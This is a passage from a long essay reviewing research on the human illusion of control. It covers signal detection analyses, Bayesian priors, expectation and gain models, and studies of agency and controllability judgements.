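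Chance pairings can therefore explain the illusion in these tasks, but only if people give them more weight than the other trials. That is a bias in how people use evidence, so it differs from even-handed tracking of contingency. It also differs from the grandiosity hypothesis, because people who only watch show the same bias.

### People who always act

Prior beliefs can also produce an illusion of control, and Lee, Chow and colleagues criticise the standard procedure for assuming that participants start without beliefs about the cue and the outcome. Suppose a woman expects a light to come on rarely unless she presses a button, as if she had already seen ten trials without a press and the light had come on in two of them. In fact it comes on half the time, whether or not she presses. If she presses on 20 of 40 trials, the light comes on in 10 of the 20 without a press, and her estimate of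 the rate without a press rises from 20% to 12/30, or 40%. If she presses on 36, it comes on in two of the other four, and her estimate rises only to 4/14, or 29%. The light comes on after 50% of her presses in both cases, so her illusion grows with how often she presses, from 10 percentage points in the first case to 21 in the second.

This belief would fade with experience. After seeing 48 of Barberia and colleagues' patients, someone who started with it would estimate that 50% recover without the drug. After 288, the estimate would be 68%. The students' predictions for untreated patients rose in much the same way, but their ratings of the drug did not fall. A prior like this may explain what people expect to happen without the action, but something else must keep the ratings high.

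Someone who always presses the button never sees how often the light comes on without a press, so she cannot compute ΔP or correct her prior guess about that rate. If she guessed 20% and the light has come on after half of her 4,000 presses, she will still credit the button with a difference of 30 percentage points.

Some participants do act on every trial, and they can hide other effects. In *Thinking fast and biased*, Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2026) had 200 people choose whether to give a drug to each of 30 patients, 80% of whom would recover regardless. The researchers expected intuitive thinkers to have stronger illusions but found no reliable link. When they looked at the data again, they traced this to participants who had given the drug to every patient. In a second experiment, they controlled how many treated and untreated patients each person saw, and the link appeared.

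## When is it rational to believe in control one does not have?

Someone who has seen a light come on by chance after she pressed a button, or who expects buttons to work because most of them do, can wrongly claim control without reasoning badly. Whether her claim is rational depends on the standard. The least demanding standard is that she responds to real evidence, claiming control more readily when the outcome fits her action better. A stricter one is that she uses the threshold of evidence that will give her the most correct answers in her present situation. A third is that her threshold works well across the situations she normally meets, even if it works badly in an unusual one.

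A judgement can meet one of these standards and fail another. A gambler who trusts his lucky hat more after a win and less after a loss is responding to evidence, but he gives a few coincidences far too much weight. If a woman moves to New York from a town where every walk button works and keeps trusting the buttons, her belief is well calibrated to her old town but wrong about most of the buttons she now presses.

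### Is it enough to respond to evidence?

Yon and colleagues rely mainly on the least demanding standard. They call a false alarm "completely rational" when noise resembles the signal, because the observer cannot tell the two apart. Yon defends the illusion the same way in his essay for general readers. Participants in the cursor experiment met this standard, since they made more false alarms as the match between hand and dot improved.

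Suppose a certain match between the participant's movements and the dot's feels the same whether the participant is moving the dot or the computer is replaying an old path. "Yes" is then the better answer only if that feeling comes from real control more often than not. If 60 in 100 such feelings come from replays, "no" is the better answer, even though the participant can't tell the two situations apart. To decide whether a false alarm was reasonable, we therefore need to know how often the feeling goes with real control.

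### What the bias cost in the cursor experiment

Participants knew they had control on half the trials, and nothing in the task made one kind of mistake worse than the other. The best threshold was therefore the one that gave the most correct answers. With 88% hits and 36% false alarms, participants were right on 76% of trials.

If the felt match varies equally on both kinds of trial, as the standard formulas assume, an unbiased observer with the same d′ of 1.53 would have a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 22%, and would be right 78% of the time. Over 300 trials, she would give five or six more correct answers than the participants.

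| In 300 trials | Participants | Unbiased observer with the same d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims of control | 132 | 117 |
| False claims of control | 54 | 33 |
| Correct answers in total | 228 | 233 or 234 |

The unbiased observer also makes 33 false claims of control, so most of the participants' illusions came from the limits of their senses, and only about 21 came from their leaning towards "yes". That leaning led participants to claim control on some 36 borderline trials where the unbiased observer would have denied it. They were wrong on those 21 and right on only 15.

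By the task's own standard, the bias was a mistake, but it did little harm because "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely to be right near the best threshold. The harm grows quickly as the threshold moves further from the best one. Someone who leaned twice as far towards "yes" would lose nearly seven percentage points instead of two.

The participants may have been responding rationally if replays vary more than control trials in how well they seem to match. In the invented example in the section on models, where they do, the best possible observer has almost the same hit and false alarm rates as the participants and is right 77% of the time.

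### When most events are controllable

In 2012, Harris and Osman argued in the philosophy journal *Synthese* that the illusion of control is a by-product of rational judgement under uncertainty. On their view, a person estimating how likely it is that she controls an outcome should use her past experience as well as the evidence in front of her. Since people have often been in situations where skill mattered, they should sometimes see skill in outcomes due to chance.

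Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much past experience can matter. Let p be the share of events that a person controls, H her hit rate and F her false alarm rate. When she reports control, the probability that she is right is

P(control | report) = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

With the rates from the cursor experiment and half of all events controllable, the probability that she has control when she believes she does is 0.44/(0.44 + 0.18), or 71%. If nine events in ten are controllable, it is 0.792/(0.792 + 0.036), or 96%. The table assumes that her hit and false alarm rates stay the same everywhere.

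| Share of events she controls | Her "yes" is right | Her "no" is right | All her answers that are right | Unbiased observer's answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| 50% | 71% | 84% | 76% | 78% |
| 65% | 82% | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 96% | 37% | 86% | 78% |

A person who controls 90% of events is mostly wrong when she denies control, and would do better to claim it every time. If she controls 10%, most of her claims of control are false. Whether the same habit of judgement is sensible or misleading therefore depends on how much she controls.

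We can also work out where the participants' habit would be ideal. When a share p of events is controllable and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the bias that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The participants' rates give a threshold c of −0.41, which is the best value when p, the share of events a person controls, is 65%. Nobody knows what that share is in everyday life, but 65% is not an unreasonable guess. Someone who was used to that share and kept the same threshold in the laboratory would show the participants' bias without having a high opinion of herself. Her threshold would still be wrong for the task, because the researchers had told her that the share was 50%.

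Environments also differ in how closely outcomes follow actions when a person does have control, as the temperamental friend and the unreliable coffee machine show. Suppose that 20% of the things a woman influences follow her actions only loosely, and that 10% of the things she does not influence seem to follow them just as loosely by coincidence. A loose match then doubles the odds that she has control. In the cursor experiment, a loose match was strong evidence against control, because the dot followed the hand exactly whenever the participant controlled the dot.

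Yon and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how closely actions and outcomes correlate in natural settings and checking whether people's judgements fit that range. They add that a person who keeps trying with the coffee machine may do well because her actions do have some effect, not because she is unrealistically optimistic. Until someone takes these measurements, the claim that people are calibrated to their usual environment is only a plausible conjecture.

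Harris and Osman's argument can also be used to interpret Langer's skill cues. In ordinary life, people more often have a choice when they can influence the result. Suppose a woman has influenced the result in half of her past tasks, and had a choice in 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Being offered a choice in a new task should raise her estimate of the probability that she can influence the result from 50% to 75%. Knowing that the task is a lottery should largely cancel this increase.

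The experiments by Klusowski and colleagues count against this application. Choosing did not make people more confident even in the two lotteries whose odds they did not know, where the cue could have had the most influence. A defender could reply that all the participants recognised the task as a lottery, so a general expectation of skill no longer mattered. But then the argument does not explain why people would have an illusion of control over lotteries at all.

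### Why people underestimate control when they have a lot of it

If people generally thought too highly of their own powers, they would overestimate their control however much they had. Most experiments give participants no control, so they cannot show whether people also overestimate it when they have some. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore varied how much control people had. They found that people overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

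The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* describes one version of the task, in which people tried to change the colour of a screen by clicking a mouse. Clicking worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85% and judged it accurately at 100%.

Noisy information can produce this pattern without any flattering belief. Suppose a woman's past experience leads her to expect 50% control on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and her impression of any particular task is typically off by 20 points. Her best estimate is a weighted average of the impression and the expectation, with a weight of 30²/(30² + 20²), or 0.69, on the impression. On average, she will then estimate about 15% control when she has none and about 85% when she has full control.

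| Actual control | Her average estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 15% | 26% |
| 85% | 74% |
| 100% | 85% |

A person can overestimate low control and underestimate high control without reasoning badly. For example, she may estimate that she has 15% control over a task when her impression is 0%. If her expectations about how much control tasks usually offer are right, the tasks that give her this impression do offer about 15% control on average, because some of those impressions are too low. But an experimenter who tests her only on tasks that offer no control will see an illusion of control every time.

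The limits of the scale have a similar effect even on someone with no expectations, because a person with complete control can only underestimate it, just as a person with none can only overestimate it. Neither account predicts that people with complete control would judge it accurately. Perhaps their impressions are hardly noisy because every click works, leaving them no failures to explain.

Moore and Healy use the same reasoning in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, where they trace mistakes in people's estimates of their own performance to imperfect information. Klusowski and colleagues list such "regressive estimates" of control among the alternative explanations for results like Langer's.

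The underestimates rule out a large general tendency to overestimate control, but not a small one. If the woman in the table added five points to every estimate, she would be 16 points too high when her control was 15% and 6 points too low when it was 85%. Researchers therefore need to compare the size of the two errors as well as their direction. In the cursor experiment, for example, false claims of control far outnumbered false denials.

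The findings about Gino's other work make it reasonable to ask whether this study is reliable. An 18-month investigation by Harvard Business School determined that she had committed academic misconduct, and the university ended her employment in May 2025 (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). Gino denies the allegations. In November, a judge ruled against her on all eight claims in her lawsuit against Harvard (Chavez 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

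Journals have retracted four of Gino's articles, and in November Joe Leif Uri (2026), in *Data Falsificada #5* on the blog Data Colada, alleged fraud in a 2011 paper on leadership. The paper on control is not among these articles, but the bloggers believe that many more of her papers contain fabricated data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who handled the data, Don Moore wrote in 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files for the control paper and that he had never had access to the raw data. He also reported that a preregistered direct replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original result, so the finding of that study is better supported than those of the other two.

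### An emotional source and a prior-based source

*Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?* (Czupryna, Kubińska and Markiewicz, 2018) tried to separate two possible sources of the illusion. The "emotional" source is involvement, which might lead people to exaggerate the effect of their actions. The "rational" source is a prior belief that one has moderate influence. Someone who adjusts this belief too little will overestimate weak influence and underestimate strong influence.

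Fifty-one finance students in Cracow watched a simulated share price move up or down in 50 steps per round. They could try to steer it upward by placing the cursor over a control field, and the researchers warned them that this might have no effect. Steering had no effect in three of the nine rounds, made a rise more likely in three, and made it less likely in three. After each round, the students estimated the probability of a rise with and without steering. The difference between these estimates is the control they thought they had, and the table shows its average for each set of three rounds.

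| Effect of steering | Real change in the probability of a rise | Change the students saw | Change the students estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | +2 points | −4 points |
| More rises | +27 points | +28 points | +13 points |
| Fewer rises | −33 points | −34 points | −19 points |

The emotional explanation predicts exaggerated effects, but Czupryna and colleagues found no exaggeration on average in any round. The prior-based explanation fit the results better, since students underestimated strong effects in both directions. However, it also predicts an illusion of control when steering does nothing, and the students showed no such illusion.

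The fifth round suggests why. The price rose in 66% of the steps when students steered and 24% when they did not, and they estimated 52% and 41%. They moved both estimates towards 50%, which shrank the difference. If the two rates are equal, moving both towards 50% keeps them equal, so this caution cannot create an illusion of control. To see control where there is none, a person must expect her actions to help, or answer on a scale that allows mistakes in only one direction.

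Czupryna and colleagues think that the students' financial training and frequent feedback may have protected them from the illusion. They also looked for signs of priors and emotion in individual students. They counted a student as prior-driven if she tended to overestimate the probability of a rise with steering in the rounds where she underestimated it without steering. They counted her as emotional if she mainly overestimated it while steering. A cluster analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar scores, put five students in an emotional group and 12 in a group whose illusion seemed to come from priors.

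These groups may have arisen by chance. Of the 49 students with enough data, 26 erred in opposite directions with and without steering and 23 erred in the same direction, which is close to what one would expect if the two errors were unrelated. Each student also gave at most nine pairs of estimates, and the researchers never measured emotion. The experiment is better evidence that people are too cautious about strong effects than that the illusion has two sources.

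### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, false claims and false denials of control have counted as equally bad. Harris and Osman's second argument is that in many important situations underestimating one's control has worse consequences than overestimating it, so people should lean towards assuming they have control.

About 23% of New York's walk buttons worked. If a working button saves 20 seconds and a press takes half a second, pressing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the button works exceeds 0.5/20, or 2.5%. A stranger to the city should press nearly every button while believing that each one probably does nothing, much as the retired professor did.

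Several evolutionary arguments hold that mistaken beliefs can be useful when their possible benefit is large compared with the harm they do. Yon and colleagues cite Johnson and Fowler's simulations, in which creatures that are too optimistic about their abilities can do better than creatures with an accurate view, and Haselton and Nettle's argument that this is most likely where overestimates do little harm. In Johnson and Fowler's model, creatures compete for resources, and overconfidence helps when the resource is valuable compared with what they lose by competing. In Foster and Kokko's 2009 model of superstition, natural selection can favour frequent mistakes about cause and effect if the occasional correct guess brings a large enough benefit.

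These arguments justify acting as if one had control, but not believing that one has it, because they don't make that belief more likely to be true. For example, an animal that runs from every rustle in the grass can survive while thinking that most rustles are only the wind.

Yes-or-no answers cannot show whether a person believes in her control or merely acts as if she had it. In the cursor experiment, participants' threshold for saying "yes" would be ideal for someone who thought she had control on 65% of trials. It would also be ideal for someone who accepted the true figure of 50% but thought that missing real control was 1.9 times as bad as claiming it falsely. If asked for the probability of control on a trial that only just persuaded them to say "yes", the first would say 50% and the second 35%.

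One could object that people cannot separate beliefs from actions so neatly. The economists Gossner and Steiner analysed an agent who cannot avoid misperceiving the world but can influence which errors she makes. Under certain conditions, she makes the best decisions when her perceptions include an illusion of control, along with overconfidence and optimism. This result is stronger than those of the evolutionary arguments because it applies to how the agent sees the situation, not only to what she does. But it shows only that the illusion is useful. The agent settles for biased perceptions because she cannot have accurate ones.

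Another reason for optimism is that people who assume they have control learn more about whether they do. Yon and colleagues cite a model by Huys and Dayan in which agents who are too pessimistic about their control miss rewards, while agents who are too optimistic do not suffer. A pessimist who never tries the button never learns that it works, whereas an optimist who tries it will soon notice if nothing happens, unless the light often comes on by itself. Her optimism hurts her only if she has to pay for each attempt, as a gambler does.

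### Can any judgement be called rational?

Any bias is ideal for some share of controllable events, which can be calculated from the formula for the best value of c. With a d′ of 1.53, a c of −1 is right for someone who expects to control 82% of events. A person who leaned towards "no" as strongly as the participants leaned towards "yes" would be right to do so if she expected to control 35%. If researchers may choose the prior after seeing the answers, they can therefore call any bias rational.

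Psychologists have had this dispute about Bayesian models in general. Bowers and Davis (2012) criticise the many claims that people perform nearly optimally in everything from vision to reasoning. Griffiths and colleagues had replied that researchers who use these models rarely claim this. Their reply defends the models as descriptions of how people combine evidence with expectations, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use such a model to show that an illusion of control is rational.

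The objection is weaker when something other than participants' answers sets the prior. In the cursor experiment, the researchers' instructions set it, so a general expectation of control cannot justify the bias unless participants had reason to doubt the instructions. Harris and Osman say the prior comes from past experience, which researchers could in principle record, as Yon and colleagues propose.

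A prior should also give way to evidence at a predictable rate, and the same prior should explain more than one answer. These conditions are hard to meet in Czupryna and colleagues' fifth round. Suppose that a student steered in 25 of the 50 steps and began with a prior centred on a 50% chance of a rise. When she steered, she saw rises in 66% of steps but estimated 52%, which would require a prior weighing as much as 175 steps of experience. When she did not steer, she saw rises in 24% of steps but estimated 41%, which would require a prior weighing about 47. Had she begun by thinking every probability equally likely, she would have estimated 65% and 26%. Giving her a separate prior for each estimate would only restate her answers.

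The same difficulty affects the comparison between the sensitivity and grandiosity hypotheses. A sensible person who has learned that she controls most of what happens around her would start closer to "yes", just like Yon and colleagues' "grandiose agent", so a shifted start point would not prove vanity. But a learned expectation of control should fall when a person spends time where little depends on her actions, whereas a belief held regardless of the evidence should not.

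## How do expectations enter judgements of control?

Expecting control may lead people to accept weaker evidence of it, to react more strongly to the evidence, or to act so often that they never find out what happens when they don't. Experimenters have looked for all three effects, mostly by telling people what to expect.

### Being told to expect control

Blackburne and colleagues told people how controllable their surroundings were and then had them judge whether they were in control. Those who expected control were better at detecting it (higher d′) and also more biased towards reporting it.

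An ordinary prior would explain only the bias. By the formula in the previous section, someone with a d′ of 1 who expects control on 61% of trials should use a threshold c of −0.45 instead of 0. She would then say "yes" more often whether or not she had control, but would be no better at telling the two cases apart.

Blackburne and colleagues explain both effects by a change in gain, the factor by which the mind multiplies evidence for control before deciding. Suppose a replayed movement gives a participant one unit of this evidence on average, and real control gives two. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added, and she says "yes" if the total exceeds 1.5. This threshold is midway between the two averages, so she has no bias. Her d′ is 1 because the averages are one standard deviation apart.

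If the gain rises to 1.3, replays give 1.3 units and real control gives 2.6. The difference between them is larger, so she tells them apart better. But both are higher while the threshold is still 1.5, so she also says "yes" more often to both. The table compares this with two other changes that an expectation might cause.

| | "Yes" when nothing matches (0 units) | "Yes" to replays (1 unit) | "Yes" to real control (2 units) | d′ | c |
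|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 7% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gain raised to 1.3 | 7% | 42% | 86% | 1.3 | −0.45 |
| Threshold lowered to 1.05 | 15% | 48% | 83% | 1.0 | −0.45 |
| Noise reduced to 0.77 | 3% | 26% | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold produces only the bias, while reducing the noise, as a participant might do by paying closer attention, produces only the better detection. Someone who did both could match the row for higher gain exactly, because raising the gain by a factor of 1.3 is mathematically the same as dividing both the noise and the threshold by 1.3. The gain model is simpler because it needs one change instead of two, and it predicts that the two will always occur together in this proportion.

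The model depends on two assumptions. First, some of the noise must enter after the gain is applied, because gain that amplified all the noise would not improve detection. Second, replays must count as weak evidence for control. If a poor match counted as evidence against control, replays might give −0.5 units and real control 0.5, with a threshold of zero. Raising the gain would then push the two further apart and reduce false alarms. The model therefore fits best with the idea, which Yon and colleagues borrowed from vision research, that people look for signs that control is present.

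To tell whether an expectation has changed the gain or just the threshold, researchers need trials with a wide range of matches. In the cursor experiment, for example, making the average curve 5% steeper would raise false alarms from 36% to 57% at a correlation of 0.88, and correct claims from 86% to 94% at a perfect match. Lowering the threshold enough to raise false alarms on the replays by the same amount would raise correct claims to 93%, which researchers could hardly distinguish from 94%.

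### Does a belief that raises the gain count as grandiosity?

According to the grandiosity hypothesis, a belief affects judgements of control whatever the evidence. In the gain model, an expectation of control has no effect when nothing matches, and its effect grows as the match improves. People's false alarms still depend on chance matches, as the sensitivity hypothesis predicts. But beliefs matter too, because people with different expectations can judge the same match differently.

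The expectations also came from the experimenters and were about the environment. A participant can believe what she is told about a task without having a high opinion of herself. She is like the hospital employee in New York who pressed the walk button because the sign said to. If the gain model applies to that employee, the sign led her to give more weight to the mornings when the walk signal came on after she pressed the button.

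We don't yet know whether a generally high opinion of one's own powers would work in the same way. If it did, the tests that Yon and colleagues used in 2020 would probably miss it. A participant whose high opinion of herself raised her gain would make false alarms mostly on close matches. In the drift diffusion model, the match would have a large weight in her decisions, but she would have no head start towards "yes". In the cursor experiment, participants with larger weights tended to have stronger illusions. Yon and colleagues took this as a sign of sensitivity, but it would also happen if some participants expected more control than others.

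The findings of Blackburne and colleagues therefore count against versions of the sensitivity hypothesis that give beliefs no role, and against versions of the grandiosity hypothesis that ignore evidence. They do not show that flattering beliefs cause the illusion, because the experiment did not require participants to hold such beliefs.

### Expectations that change how often people act

In the treatment tasks, an expectation can also influence the judgement by changing which evidence people collect. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* (Yarritu and Matute, 2015) tested this by changing one sentence in the instructions. Fifty-one internet users played a doctor treating an imaginary disease and chose whether to give a drug to each of 100 patients. Half read that eight of the first ten patients who had taken the drug had recovered. The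 others read that eight of the first ten who had not taken it had recovered. Both statements matched what participants then saw, since 80% of patients recovered with or without the drug.

| What participants read | Patients they gave the drug | Average rating of the drug (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten treated patients recovered | 74% | 65 |
| Eight of ten untreated patients recovered | 45% | 45 |

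The second group varied more in how many patients they treated. Some members treated nearly everyone, but the most common choice was to treat fewer than one patient in ten, and three treated nobody. In the first group, four people treated everybody.

Yarritu and Matute then asked how much of the 20-point difference in ratings came from the difference in treatment. Among people who had read the same sentence, ratings were 0.67 points higher for each extra percentage point of patients treated. The first group's treatment rate was 29 percentage points higher, which accounts for 29 × 0.67, or about 19.5, of the 20 points. That leaves almost no direct effect of the sentence on ratings.

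However, people who believed in the drug for reasons of their own may have both used it more and rated it higher, in which case the number of treatments would not have caused the ratings. The two groups also experienced chance correlations between the drug and recovery that differed by about half a standard deviation (p = .07). Yarritu and Matute doubt that this mattered, but under the sensitivity hypothesis such a difference should affect ratings.

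In Yarritu and Matute's second experiment, participants no longer chose who took the drug. Instead, 114 new people read one of the two sentences and then watched 100 patients, of whom either 80% or 50% had taken the drug. Those who saw more treated patients rated the drug higher, although the effect was small. Which sentence they read had no reliable effect. Yarritu and Matute concluded that expectations affect the illusion by changing what people do.

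Vera, Montoro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond mediation*, disagree. In their online experiment with 150 psychology students, expectations influenced judgements directly as well as through behaviour. Students who expected the medicine to work better had a stronger illusion. Those who expected less of it were more likely to consider other causes. In the study by Lovibond and colleagues, people with little or no illusion also attributed the recoveries to other causes.

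The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first experiment by Yarritu and Matute estimated a direct effect of half a point, with a standard error of 7.4 points. Its data are therefore compatible with a direct effect of up to about 15 points in either direction, and it was too small to rule out the effect that Vera and colleagues found.

The students' behaviour suggests one way a direct effect could arise. Vera and colleagues found that some students gave the medicine on every trial and others on none. A student who never gives the medicine sees no treated patients, so her rating can only come from what she expected. A student who always gives it also bases her rating partly on a prior guess, as does someone who always presses a button.

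Expectations may also distort how people weigh the evidence they do see. Yarritu and Matute describe an older proposal by Alloy and Tabachnik that people overestimate how many cases they have seen that fit their beliefs and underestimate how many don't. Someone who believes in a drug would remember too many treated patients who recovered and too few who did not. When Chapman and Chapman paired diagnostic signs and symptoms at random, people tended to see the connections they already believed in. Fugelsang and Thompson found that people paid less attention to the real contingency when a cause seemed implausible.

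None of these expectations has to be flattering. The beliefs that Chapman and Chapman studied, for example, concerned other people's symptoms.

### What people believe before they see any evidence

Lee, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task*, measured people's initial beliefs about whether an invented chemical affected cell growth. Before seeing any evidence, 58 people each divided 20 virtual balls among five possibilities: the chemical strongly prevented growth, weakly prevented it, had no effect, weakly caused it or strongly caused it. Another 43 people skipped this step. Everyone then saw 48 tissue samples, half of them treated with the chemical, and cells grew in half of the treated samples and half of the untreated ones.

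To measure how far a person leaned towards a cause, the researchers multiplied the number of balls on each of the five options by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and added the results. Someone who put 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6 balls on them would score −4 − 2 + 0 + 6 + 12 = 12. The correct score after seeing the samples was zero, with all 20 balls on "no effect". Someone who put four balls on each option because she had no idea would also score zero, and a single rating would not distinguish her from someone who correctly put all 20 on "no effect".

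Participants who stated their beliefs before seeing the 48 samples at first leaned clearly towards a cause and put very little belief in "no effect". After the samples, they put most of their belief in "no effect" and no longer leaned towards a cause. Participants who had not stated their beliefs beforehand still leaned towards a cause after the samples, and gave the chemical a rating reliably above zero. Having to consider every possibility beforehand seems to have protected the first group from the illusion.

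Stating their beliefs beforehand did not protect people from the illusion in a second experiment, in which 99 people judged whether a drug helped patients recover from a new disease. Those who stated their beliefs again began by leaning towards the view that the drug worked. They lost much of this lean but not all of it, and ended with about the same illusion as those who had not stated their beliefs. It is therefore uncertain whether asking people beforehand helps in general. Lee and colleagues had also expected the initial lean to be stronger for the drug than for the chemical, since people develop drugs to treat diseases, but it was not.

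The initial lean may be a reasonable response to the question, since a scientist who has to find out what a chemical does to cells probably has some reason to think it does something. This lean would add to the illusion in any experiment that ended before the evidence had corrected it. The students in Barberia and colleagues' experiment, who kept their belief in the drug through 288 patients, saw frequent treatment and frequent recovery. The chemical and cell growth each occurred only half of the time, so fewer joint occurrences supported the initial lean, which may be why experience corrected it more easily.

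### Confidence that the action was the cause

Several researchers have modelled how people might combine expectations with evidence. Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, propose that the sense of agency is a person's confidence that her action caused the outcome, given when each seemed to happen. Their main example is a woman who presses a button and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later.

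The woman perceives the times of the press and the tone with some error and a slight delay. She considers whether the press caused the tone, in which case the tone should follow after a typical interval of about 230 milliseconds, or whether the two are unrelated and could be any length of time apart. She also has a prior probability that the press was the cause. Her confidence that it was the cause is high if the interval seems close to 230 milliseconds, her prior is high and her senses are precise.

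The model explains a known effect, in which people perceive a voluntary press and the tone that follows as closer together than they were. In experiments, people perceived the press 6 milliseconds late and the tone 15 milliseconds late on average, so a 250-millisecond interval seems to last 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 milliseconds. If the woman concludes that she caused the tone, she corrects this almost all the way to the expected 230, and the two events seem closer together. When researchers caused a muscle twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, people perceived the movement 83 milliseconds late. The interval then seemed to last 250 + 15 − 83 = 182 milliseconds, and correcting it towards 230 made the events seem further apart, as the experiment had found.

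Bias could enter the model through the prior or through the expected interval between action and effect, and neither kind requires a high opinion of oneself. Someone who expected her actions to take effect after about a second would attribute different coincidences to herself than someone who expected an instant effect.

However, Legaspi and Toyoizumi chose the priors that made the model fit, rather than measuring people's priors independently. They note that the prior has much the same effect as another setting, how much the interval varies when the press is the cause, which they kept fixed. For one experiment, in which people heard the tone against background noise, the fitted prior was 0.9 when the tone was clear and 0.5 when it was hardest to hear. A belief about whether buttons cause tones should not depend on how well one can hear the tone, so the fitted prior probably includes something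 else, such as how far people trusted their hearing.

### Do people allow for their own noisy senses?

To combine expectations with evidence optimally, a person needs to know how reliable the evidence is. Suppose that the mismatch between her movement and what she sees averages 0 when she has control and 2 when she does not, and that she rightly expects to have control 80% of the time. In good light, her impressions of the mismatch vary with a standard deviation of 1, and she will be right most often if she judges that she has control whenever the mismatch seems to be below 1.7. In poor light, the standard deviation is 2, and the best cutoff rises to 3.8 because she has to rely more on her expectation. If she kept the 3.8 cutoff in good light, she would claim control on 96% of the occasions when she had none.

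In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (2022), Constant, Salomon and colleagues tested whether people make this kind of allowance. Participants moved an index finger out of sight while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement, either at once or after a delay of 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds. They then rated their agency from 1 to 6. In half the conditions, the researchers dimmed the virtual scene, which made the delays harder to notice. In a separate task, people had to pick which of two movements was undelayed, and they were right 10 percentage points less often in dim light.

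Ratings of control fell as the delay grew, dropping by about 2 points in bright light and 1.2 points in dim light between no delay and 200 milliseconds. Constant and colleagues compared two models of why dim light made the ratings less extreme. In one, people estimate how noisy their impressions are and report the probability that their judgement of control is correct. In the other, they rate the delay as it seems to them, without estimating the noise, and spread their ratings evenly over the range of impressions they get in that light.

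The second model fitted the agency ratings better, but it did not fit people's confidence when they had to say which of two movements felt more like their own. People therefore seem able to take account of noise in some judgements, but they don't seem to do so when they rate agency. This need not contradict Legaspi and Toyoizumi, who suggest that precision affects an immediate feeling of agency, because a rating could summarise that feeling without a further check on its reliability.

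If people spread their ratings over the range they encounter, their judgements of control will depend on what else they have seen. A delay of 100 milliseconds would get a middling rating among delays from 0 to 200 milliseconds, and the highest rating among delays from 100 to 300. In a task where a person never has control, the closest chance matches would then look like control because they were the best matches the person saw. Constant and colleagues did not test this, since people in their task often saw the virtual hand move exactly with their own.

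### Expecting one's actions to be reliable

The previous section mentioned simulated agents who miss rewards because they are too pessimistic about control. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, describe a closely related model that shows how this happens. They treat a belief in control as an expectation that repeating an action will bring the same result again. The predicted probability of result r after an action is

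P(r) = [α × B(r) + N(r)] / (α + N)

Here N is how often the person has tried the action, N(r) is how often it brought result r, and B(r) is the probability she would give r without any experience. The number α is the weight of her initial guess, measured in trials. If α is small, she expects actions to be reliable and therefore believes strongly in control.

A person who thinks a light is equally likely to come on or stay off presses a button once, and the light comes on. If her α is 0.1, she now expects the light after the next press with a probability of (0.1 × 0.5 + 1)/1.1, or 95%. If her α is 10, she expects it with a probability of only (10 × 0.5 + 1)/11, or 55%. A single coincidence therefore changes her expectation much more when her α is low. With more presses, her expectation would approach the light's true frequency in either case, but her earliest results would have more influence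 if her α were low.

The expectation also affects what people try. Huys and colleagues give the example of a slot machine that has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2, next to an untried machine that might pay anything from 1 to 5, an average of 3. The known machine is better if only one turn is left, but with two turns left, someone who strongly believes in control should try the new one. If it pays 4 or 5, she can play it again and expect the same payout, and otherwise she can go back to the known machine. Her two turns are worth an average of 3 + (0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 3.2) = 6.72, compared with 6.4 for staying with the known machine. Someone who thinks that payouts never repeat has no reason to explore.

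Huys and colleagues tested the model on 32 people who chose among slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. People's choices had an average probability of 0.54 under the model, compared with 0.48 under a simple learning rule and 0.37 under guessing. People therefore seem to look ahead and to differ in how reliable they expect outcomes to be.

This idea of control differs from contingency, as the researchers acknowledge. A light that comes on every time, whether or not anyone presses the button, is perfectly reliable, but ΔP is zero. A person biased to expect reliable outcomes would show an illusion of control only if she also failed to check what happened when she did something else.

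### The actor and the spectator

In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022) propose a model in which people judge control by comparing two sets of predictions. The "actor" predicts the next event from the current situation and the person's action, and the "spectator" predicts it from the situation alone. If the actor predicts better, the action must make a difference.

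In their task, participants moved between three shapes by choosing one of three colours. The next shape depended on either the chosen colour or the current shape, according to hidden rules that changed without warning. Every few trials, the researchers asked the participant which shape would follow if she chose blue, for example, and which would follow if she chose yellow. Different answers showed that she thought her choice mattered, so the researchers didn't have to ask her about control.

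Suppose a participant is on the circle, chooses blue and gets a square. If squares have followed this combination 90% of the time, but the circle only 40% of the time overall, the difference of 50 percentage points is evidence that she caused the change. If both figures are 90%, the square would have come anyway, so it is not evidence that she caused the change. The model adds up these differences over recent trials and infers control when the total passes a threshold.

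This model described people's answers better than an actor-only model across three experiments, with 50, 32 and 54 people. In the first experiment, it correctly predicted 72% of people's judgements about whether they had control, compared with 67% for the actor-only model.

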